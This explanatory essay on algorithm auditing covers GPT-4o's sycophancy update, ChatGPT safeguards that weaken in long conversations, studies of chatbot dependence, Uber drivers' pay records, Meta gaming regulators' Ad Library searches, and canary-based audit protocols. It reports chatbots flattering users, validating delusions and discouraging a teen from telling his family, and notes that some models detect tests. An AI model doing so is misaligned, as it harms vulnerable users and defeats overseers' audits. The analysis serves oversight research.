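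In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which grade answers to fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the user data, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

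*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In the A/B tests, users of the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, a measure the product team had come to value highly. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model too readily prolonged conversations and validated users. Three employees said this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem.

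The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

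An input-output audit could have caught the flattery because it was obvious in single answers. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. But outsiders could not query the update before its release, and OpenAI did not announce it properly, so an auditor would have needed to notice first that the system had changed. Explaining the change required records that only OpenAI held: the rejected versions, the weights on the reward signals, the ratings, the return rates and the testers' objections.

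Users exposed the problem within a weekend. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) had described how ordinary users often find faults that formal audits miss. For example, Twitter users discovered that the site's image-cropping software favoured white faces, although the company said it had tested it for bias.

Complaints are a much less reliable sign of harm when people enjoy what is harming them. In March 2025, before the update, users had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about incredible conversations with a chatbot that they said understood them as no person had. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from late March, and Altman's description of recent updates as "too sycophant-y and annoying" covered that version too. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that users were in revolt, partly because they found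 its replacement cold.

A later experiment suggests that the A/B result was not a fluke. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. A company that ranks versions by what users prefer after a short trial will often pick the sycophantic version.

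### Safeguards that weaken as conversations grow

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his death. He had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said the model could correctly point to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. The company was also still working on making the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another.

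Even a small weakening of a safeguard over a long conversation can matter a great deal to a heavy user. Suppose a safeguard fails in 0.1% of replies early in a conversation and in 2% of replies after the two-hundredth message. An auditor who sends 1,000 opening messages should expect about one failure. A user who sends 100 messages after the two-hundredth has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of seeing at least one failure, if failures are independent.

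By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people in mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened anyway. OpenAI had the conversations, which might have helped answer these questions, but its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not signs of distress. An auditor would therefore have learned little about the problem from OpenAI's internal reports and would have needed the conversations themselves, which raises serious privacy concerns.

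After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an outside auditor who recruited 1,000 typical users would expect to find fewer than one such user.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI put reliability in longer, harder conversations at over 95%. That month, a Stanford team found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, but the team's director, Nina Vasan, said the chatbot could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

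In May 2026, ChatGPT gained "safety summaries", short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), its latest updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests used simulated high-risk conversations and measured the model's responses rather than what happened to anyone afterwards.

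### Randomised studies of chatbot use

Even a complete transcript may not show whether a user became lonelier or stopped seeing friends. To find that out, researchers have to follow people over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The participants sent and received more than 300,000 messages. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

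Across all conditions, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes such as holidays or the season. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time chatting, but this advantage faded with heavy use.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone who became lonelier during the study may well have chatted more as a result. MIT Media Lab describes these findings as correlations.

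The study also provides little evidence about the worst cases. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, whereas some of the people in the Times investigation talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. At a rate of 0.07%, the expected number of participants showing signs of psychosis or mania would be only 0.7.

A larger trial tested whether a single session shows the same effects as many. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. In one experiment, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions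 a month later.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A month of daily use of a warm version raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. A one-session test would therefore have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the warm versions and missed their growing attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one, one additional person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

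The warm versions did not measurably improve or worsen emotional or social health. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats also had little effect on most outcomes, which suggests that memory does not explain every effect of long use.

Two studies from 2026 looked at relationships with other people. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who discussed their problems with a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The effect is small, and stored memories cannot explain it because the chatbots in this study forgot each conversation once it ended.

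Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, for about a year. People who kept up intensive use reported lower well-being, which the researchers linked mainly to less time with others in person. The study was not an experiment, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. That survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw and chat more.

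Not every trial finds an effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days, with no overall difference in loneliness or social health between the groups. Together, the experiments suggest that a few weeks of light use have little effect on the average adult. They do not show how months of heavy use affect the people most at risk, and randomly assigning such people to heavy use would be hard to justify.

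### Auditing the interaction

In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (August 2026), Cha argues that audits of personalised AI should examine the interaction between user and system. In her view, auditors wrongly assume that they can specify harms without observing real use, that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way, and that harms stay the same over time. For example, a user may at first welcome food recommendations based on their culture but later find them reductive, a change that testing the recommendations alone would not detect.

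Cha proposes that users be able to mark harmful moments as they happen, explain them if they wish, and adopt or reject descriptions written by others with similar experiences. She prefers this to having the system learn what each user finds harmful, which she argues would put the most work on people whose views differ from the system's defaults. They would have to sit through more bad answers, correct them, and reveal more about themselves.

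This might work well for stereotyping, but less well for the harms in the OpenAI cases. Cha restricts her argument to harms that users can recognise and report. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and while he believed it, he had little reason to report a problem. The reports would also go through the provider, which could ignore them, as Cha acknowledges. Her first criticism also goes a little too far, because researchers had specified sycophancy as a harm and built a test for it years before the GPT-4o update.

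### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Auditors can also have one language model play the user and talk to the chatbot under test for many turns. This is cheap and puts no vulnerable person at risk. Wang and colleagues recommend it as an improvement on memoryless tests. When they gave a model an invented description of the user, its recommendations varied as much as those real users had received, and sometimes more. They therefore want providers to share anonymised or realistic synthetic user profiles, so that auditors can match the simulated population to the real one.

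Some researchers have checked their simulations against people. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) used simulated users to count how often chatbots behaved as if they were human. It then compared the impressions of 1,101 real participants who had talked to either a more humanlike system or a less humanlike one. This is a sensible check, but the simulated conversations lasted only five turns. As late as October 2025, *SimulatorArena* (2025) reported that no benchmark systematically tested whether simulated users were good proxies for human evaluation.

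The evidence since then is mostly discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, rarely showed realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made AI agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Better simulators are possible. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that training simulators on real conversations substantially lowers the apparent performance of the assistants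 they test.

Most of these studies involved practical tasks such as shopping, so their findings may not fully apply to emotional dependence. But some of the flaws would matter even more there. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that simulated users often cannot abandon the goal the experimenter gave them, and whether a person leaves or keeps coming back is central to dependence. The grading can also fail. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five language models were unreliable at judging how a user's history should affect a reply, even when given the full history, and people did substantially better.

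Simulation is most useful for questions about the chatbot's own behaviour. An auditor can write a 300-message conversation and check whether the safeguards still work at the end. *CoMPASS* (2026) uses simulated users who are isolated and almost totally dependent on the chatbot, to see whether it encourages them. Those users are extreme by design, so the results can't be used to estimate how many real people are in that position. A simulated user also can't become lonelier or lose touch with friends, so auditors still have to study real people to measure harm to the user.

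Real conversations can narrow part of this gap. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cuts off 150 real sessions partway through and compares what a simulator writes next with what the user actually wrote. Users can also give auditors their chat histories, as Uber drivers did with their pay records. The provider does not have to agree to this, but people who volunteer their records may differ from those who don't.

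## Uber's pay algorithm: an audit built on drivers' own records

Uber drivers in the UK can see what they earn from each trip, but not what the passenger paid. Uber sets both amounts. It used to charge by distance and time and keep a fixed 20% of the fare, later 25%, so a driver who knew one figure could work out the other. In February 2023, Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London. It now calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the route, the time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors it does not disclose. It also stopped listing fares in drivers' weekly earnings reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

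*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared drivers' pay before and after this change. Uber had not agreed to an audit, so the researchers pooled records that 258 drivers had obtained using their legal right to a copy of their personal data.

### Why outsiders can't query the pay algorithm

An auditor can't repeat an Uber pay offer the way they can repeat a search on a flight-booking site. Each offer goes to a particular driver at a particular place and moment, and it disappears once someone accepts the trip. The next offer depends on how many other drivers are nearby and which trips they turn down. An auditor posing as a driver would need a licence and a car, would have to carry real passengers, and would still see only one driver's offers.

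The passenger's side is easier to test because anyone with the app can request a price. Researchers have studied Uber's surge pricing (higher prices at busy times) in American cities and found that fares differ between neighbourhoods. But auditors can no longer work out what the driver earns from the fare.

Even a complete list of offers would leave out the time drivers spend waiting for them. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's ruling that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber still pays them only from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. It can therefore add drivers at little cost to itself, which makes every driver wait longer between trips, an interaction harm that can't be seen in any single offer.

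### How the drivers got their records

European data-protection law, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, gives people the right to ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, through a data subject access request. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use this right, made the requests for drivers who had authorised it by affidavit.

Getting Uber to comply with the law had taken years of pressure. In 2020, four British drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to demand their data and an explanation of its algorithms (DutchNews.nl, 2020). The appeal court ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding information needed to explain algorithmic decisions (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing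 to comply with an April ruling about automated dismissals. The Dutch data-protection authority separately fined Uber €10 million, partly for making it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to access their personal data (Digital Watch, *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*).

Binns and colleagues used replies that Uber sent between October 2023 and December 2024. The replies covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024, with at least 100,000 in each year. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. The researchers worked out what the fields meant from Uber's guidance, drivers' weekly earnings reports and conversations with drivers. They removed names and replaced each driver's ID with a code.

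Drivers also helped choose what to measure. At a workshop with 15 of them, one described asking a passenger what she had paid. She said £64, and he had received £32. Others said they were spending more time waiting, which they blamed on a recruitment drive. The researchers therefore measured waiting time and Uber's share of fares.

### A year of missing fares

Uber's replies to the data requests included the passenger's fare, even though the company had removed it from drivers' weekly reports. The replies did not include trip IDs, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times.

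The fare data had a bigger problem from February 2022 to February 2023. Before then, a field called "original fare" showed what the passenger had paid, and a separate file listed Uber's commission. In February 2022, the fare field stopped matching passengers' payments and the commission entries disappeared. At the time, Uber was switching to having passengers pay it directly, in response to the Supreme Court ruling. The field appeared to return to normal when dynamic pricing began, and drivers and customers confirmed that it again showed the real fare.

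The researchers left the missing period out of their analysis of Uber's share. That period is the year just before dynamic pricing, which would have made the best comparison. Their "before" figure comes instead from older records and the 25% commission that Uber advertised.

The researchers and Uber also calculate the company's share differently. Binns and colleagues used the full fare before any promotional discount and ignored costs such as London's congestion charge. Uber subtracts discounts and such costs from its share in the weekly averages it began showing drivers in December 2024.

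### Pay before and after dynamic pricing

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

*Hourly pay is adjusted for inflation, excludes drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance, and compares the years before and after dynamic pricing. The surplus figures compare January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024.*

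Drivers' hourly pay fell by 14% when waiting time is counted but by only 3% when it is left out, so most of the fall came from longer unpaid waits. Their average waiting time had risen by more than an hour a week since 2022. In most months from 2023 onwards, they spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

Uber had told reporters that its share remained stable, and the mean supports this. But the share now varies widely. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others, and only 46% of drivers still received at least 75% of the fare on average.

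Uber can also keep more money overall while its mean share stays the same. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £14 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £6.60 of the £24, or 27.5%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber took larger shares of more expensive trips. They use this to explain a 38% rise in Uber's surplus, the revenue from each hour on a trip after paying the driver. Inflation may also explain part of the rise, because they say they adjusted the hourly pay figures for inflation but don't say whether they adjusted the surplus.

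Reuben Binns, who led the study, made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford (2025) announcement: "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The evidence for this is weak. The researchers grouped trips by Uber's share and found that trips with a larger share had higher fares and lower pay per minute. But a higher fare or lower pay makes Uber's share larger, so this grouping would produce much the same pattern even if fares and pay were unrelated. The pattern therefore does not show that a driver would earn less per minute by taking a more expensive trip.

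To study inequality, the researchers looked at the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before dynamic pricing to a year after. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change and then diverged, though the gap narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. Some divergence was inevitable because the researchers had grouped drivers by whether their pay fell, so the number of drivers whose pay fell is better evidence of harm than the widening gap. The groups did not clearly differ in hours or experience, but the drivers whose pay rose tended to accept more of the trips they were offered.

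Drivers had also complained that they could no longer predict what a trip would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day, then tested models trained on one year's trips on trips from other years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Models trained and tested on 2023 trips scored 0.86. Pay in 2023 was therefore still predictable, but apparently under new rules that drivers would have to learn.

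Some of the study's results do not fit this explanation. Models trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024, although they were not trained on dynamic pricing. If the new system had made drivers' old knowledge useless, these models should have failed too. A score as low as −54 might instead mean that Uber had changed how it recorded one of the variables, as it did with the fare field.

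### Uber's response

Uber rejected the study, with a spokesperson saying, "We do not recognise the figures in this report" (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). The company said that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that their weekly summaries showed how much Uber and the driver had each received. Neither point contradicts the study. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more drivers join or existing drivers work longer, and a weekly average does not show Uber's share of any particular trip.

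In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange filed a collective action in Amsterdam over Uber's pay system, covering about 241,000 drivers. The consultancy Oxera estimated that affected UK drivers' hourly pay had fallen by £3.44 in real terms, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. This is close to the £3.14 fall that Binns and colleagues found, but it adds only limited support to their finding because Oxera also relied on driver data and was working for the claimants.

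The drivers also allege that Uber learns how little each of them will accept and offers them different pay for the same job. In the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, Uber denied adjusting offers to an individual driver's behaviour. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had earlier spoken of "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based partly on their behaviour. Uber could choose which drivers get which trips without personalising pay. To settle the question, an auditor would need to compare offers made to different drivers for the same trip. Uber could supply these, but the records of 258 drivers, out of about 100,000 in the UK, are unlikely to include many such offers.

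### How far the records can be trusted

The study's main strength is that it measured what happened to real drivers in the market. The auditors did not have to invent inputs or guess how drivers would respond. The records also came from Uber's own systems, so they included information that no driver could have copied from the app.

The drivers chose to take part, and those with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to sign up. Binns and colleagues describe the sample as slightly younger than the comparison groups. In the sample, 58% were under 40, compared with 32% of private-hire drivers in figures from London's transport regulator and 52% of drivers in a 2019 study using Uber's own records. Comparing the same 114 drivers over time prevents differences between old and new recruits from distorting the result, but it leaves out anyone who quit or joined during those two years.

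Uber also controlled what the files contained. The researchers could check some fares with the people who paid them but could not check whether every file was complete. A provider trying to frustrate this kind of audit could change the meaning of a field or leave out the numbers that link one table to another. Either change could look like ordinary software maintenance.

It is also hard to tell how much of the fall in pay came from dynamic pricing. The changes in how Uber splits fares are a direct result of the new system. But if Uber recruited many more drivers at the same time, as the workshop participants believed, waiting times would have risen under the old pricing too. Passenger demand and traffic may also have changed. Comparing cities that got dynamic pricing early with those that got it later would help, but Uber did not publish exact dates, and most drivers in the sample worked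 in London.

A regulator can demand evidence that drivers do not have. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million after finding that the company had deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, had received the original complaint in 2020. The fine did not concern pay, and Uber said it would appeal.

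### Data donation and browser extensions

The study is a form of data donation, in which people give researchers records about themselves. Donors can often avoid a formal legal request by using a website's download button or sharing what an app shows them. In the United States, the FairFare project collects drivers' data to estimate Uber's share of fares. The project influenced a Colorado law requiring platforms to tell drivers the fare before they accept a trip. Collecting data through downloads or apps is faster than pursuing a company through regulators and courts, but it can miss information that the company keeps out of the app, as Uber did with UK fares.

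Donated records describe what has already happened, but isolating an algorithm's effect requires a randomised experiment. Researchers can run one on a website without the provider's permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that alters each page before they see it.

Lam, Pandit and colleagues argue in *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023) that auditors should test users' responses as well as the algorithm's output. They recorded the advertisements that 244 people saw for a week, then paired participants at random and showed each the other's advertisements for a second week. Average interest fell from 3.89 to 2.74 on a seven-point scale, so targeting made advertisements more appealing. But participants' interest in their partners' advertisements rose by about 17% over the week of exposure, which suggests that familiarity accounts for some of targeting's apparent success. The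 evidence is tentative because no group kept its own advertisements for both weeks.

Other researchers have used extensions to change the order of posts on social media, which Meta had previously allowed only in studies that it helped to run. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify hostile political posts in the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. After a week with these posts ranked lower, participants felt 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale than a control group. In a parallel experiment, adding such posts made people 2.5 points colder. The researchers could not search all of X's posts, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds.

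*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points. They reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased time on X by 0.32, so a less divisive feed need not reduce the time people spend on a platform. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropping out had biased the comparison.

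These experiments provide stronger causal evidence than the Uber study, but they cover less of the system. The extensions worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. They also changed what a few thousand volunteers read without changing what everyone else posted. If a platform adopted a new ranking for all its users, politicians and journalists might write differently to suit it. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefit, but their experiment could not test that.

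In *Why am I seeing this*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced volunteers with simulated users who had realistic browsing histories, and compared the advertisements that websites showed to each simulated user. This method works for websites but not for Uber's pay algorithm, because a simulated driver cannot carry passengers.

A browser extension would not help with Uber either, because drivers receive offers in a phone app and researchers cannot change what Uber pays. Uber itself could run the experiment by switching between fixed and dynamic pricing in randomly chosen cities and weeks. Randomising individual drivers would work less well, because drivers on different pay systems would compete for the same trips, so each driver's choices would affect what the others were offered.

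## Meta's advertisement library in Japan: when the provider knows the test

The gap in Uber's fare data may have been a side effect of ordinary software changes. In Japan, Meta employees set out to improve the results of a test they knew regulators were running.

In 2024, Facebook and Instagram showed Japanese users many fraudulent investment advertisements and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Reuters reviewed internal Meta documents about the problem, and Carrier Management (2025) reprinted its report. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. The company estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue.

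### Cleaning up the searches

Meta's Ad Library is a public website where anyone can search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. Japanese regulators searched it to see how well Meta was dealing with scams, a method that one internal document called a "simple test". This was in effect an input-output audit, with keywords as the inputs and lists of advertisements as the outputs.

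Meta employees worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most often to find scams in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted any advertisements that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms. They aimed to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". According to a later memo, they found fewer than 100 such advertisements in the final week and none in the last four days. A legislator from the ruling party told a local news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the rules Meta had feared.

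Meta later used the method in other countries. A fuller reprint, Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), quotes a document about a "vast keyword list by country" that imitated regulators' likely searches. Meta also made the library show only active advertisements by default, which hid past scams, and repeated its fraud checks on every advertisement that a new search returned. After that change, a search altered what it was supposed to measure, because advertisements that nobody searched for did not get the extra check.

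Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said it was "disingenuous" to call the removal of scam advertisements misleading. He pointed out that Meta also deleted the ads from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams for users to see. He also said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the clean-up "regulatory theater".

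Stone is right that each deletion removed an advertisement from the platform, but the searches could greatly exaggerate the improvement. If 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' searches return 500, deleting those 500 reduces scams by 5%, while the searches show a fall of 100%. Reuters gave no figure for how many scams remained outside the searches. The fall in user reports is better evidence, because users report what appears in their own feeds, but it covers a later period and is not specific to Japan.

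Taiwan got a different response from Meta when it ordered platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan, and the company complied. Taiwan's digital ministry said that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96% over the past year, though it had also introduced its own scanning system and a site for public reports. In its own tests in Taiwan and other places that required verification, Meta found an immediate fall of up to 29%.

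Those tests also revealed an interaction harm. When Meta blocked an advertisement in Taiwan, its delivery system showed the ad more often to users in other countries where the advertiser was also buying space. A Taiwanese regulator with perfect data about only Taiwan would have missed this increase.

### How few answers a provider has to change

Meta changed what was on its platform, but a provider can also leave its system unchanged and give the auditor false answers, which is audit manipulation in the strict sense. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) open *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* with the Japanese case, then calculate how much a provider would have to falsify to pass a fairness audit.

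Suppose an auditor asks a lender for decisions on *n* applicants from two groups. Let *d* be the demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' approval rates. The lender passes if the size of the gap, |*d*|, is no more than a tolerance *ε*. Changing one decision in a group of 200 moves that group's approval rate by 1/200. A single change therefore has the most effect in the smaller group, whose size is $n_{\min}$, and reduces the gap by at most $1/n_{\min}$. To pass, a lender whose gap is too large must change at least this many answers, rounded up:

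$$m = (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

With 400 applicants split evenly between the groups, a lender whose gap is 0.01 over the tolerance needs to change 2 answers (0.01 × 200) to hide the excess. Hiding an excess of 0.10 would take 20 changes. If the smaller group had 40 applicants, 4 changes could hide that excess, so an unbalanced audit set makes cheating easier.

To catch false answers, the auditor can include canaries, which are queries whose true answers it already knows. Let *k* be the number of canaries and *q* their effectiveness, meaning the probability that the provider cannot tell a canary from the other queries. The chance that the provider changes at least one canary and gives itself away is

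$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

With 2 changed answers out of 400, 5 canaries and an effectiveness of 0.8, the chance of catching the lender is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. The auditor would need well over 100 canaries for an even chance. With language models, a canary can also fail because some models detect tests on their own.

The true answers are harder to get than the formula suggests. Godinot and colleagues propose either crowdsourcing them or querying the provider's public service. Crowdsourcing produces the correct answer, but the auditor needs the answer that ordinary users get, which is often wrong even when the provider is honest. The models in their experiments were between 66% and 95% accurate. At 66%, an honest provider would get about a third of crowdsourced canaries wrong and appear to be cheating. Querying the public service avoids this problem, as long as the company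 doesn't recognise the auditor there too.

### Hiding the audit set

The lender in this example can cheat cheaply because it knows which 400 answers count. Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol that hides them in a larger set:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider records its decision on every application. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a code that commits it to those decisions without revealing them.
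3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and retrieves only those decisions, without letting the provider see which ones it has picked.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 decisions.

The third step uses private information retrieval. The auditor encrypts a list that has a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider combines the encrypted list with its table of decisions, without decrypting the list, and returns a result that only the auditor can read. In tests of an existing version, retrieving an entry from a one-gibibyte table took about 0.12 seconds. The provider has to label five times as many applications as in an ordinary audit of 400, but it reveals no more decisions.

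A dishonest lender now has to make its decisions look fair on whichever 400 applications the auditor happens to draw. Let $d_C$ be the gap in the whole candidate set, $N_{\min}$ the size of the smaller group in that set, and *δ* the risk of failing that the lender will accept. The main theorem gives this number of changes, again rounded up:

$$m = \left(|d_C| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}$$

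Suppose the two groups are equal in size, the excess gap is still 0.01 and the lender accepts a 5% risk. The square root is then about 0.209, so the lender changes (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 answers. Of these changes, 10 hide the gap and the other 210 protect the lender against an unlucky draw. With five canaries, the auditor would now catch the lender about 37% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues prove that 220 changes are enough for a lender to pass with 95% probability. They call this a lower bound on the effort of cheating, but the proof does not show that a lender needs that many changes. The safety margin depends on which statistical inequality they use. A tighter one in their appendix lowers the total to 198, and the usual normal approximation, with approval rates near one half, lowers it to about 84.

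| Audit of 400 answers, excess gap of 0.01 | Changed answers | Chance of detection with 5 canaries |
|---|---|---|
| Provider knows the audit set | 2 | 2% |
| Hidden among 2,000, main theorem | 220 | 37% |
| Hidden among 2,000, tighter inequality | 198 | 34% |
| Hidden among 2,000, normal approximation | about 84 | about 16% |

Even on the least favourable of these estimates, hiding the audit set makes a large difference. But the example is strange, because 400 answers are too few to measure a gap to within 0.01. Under the same normal approximation, a lender that changed nothing would pass about 41% of the time by luck.

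The theorem also applies here only if the tolerance is above about 0.21, because the lender has to bring the gap in the candidate set down to *ε* − 0.209, and the size of a gap cannot be negative. That tolerance is very loose. American regulators often use an "80% rule", under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's, and Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, translate this into a maximum gap of 0.2. With a stricter tolerance, the theorem gives no number, and honest lenders may also fail because of the random draw. At 0.05, a lender with no gap in the candidate set would fail about a quarter of the time. A larger audit set would reduce both problems.

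The experiments on real data have the same weakness. Godinot and colleagues simulated providers that wanted to hide half their gap, in seven settings based on credit-card, criminal-justice and hate-speech data. With 50 canaries, their protocol raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% in the best case, race in the criminal-justice data. In the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidate set, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

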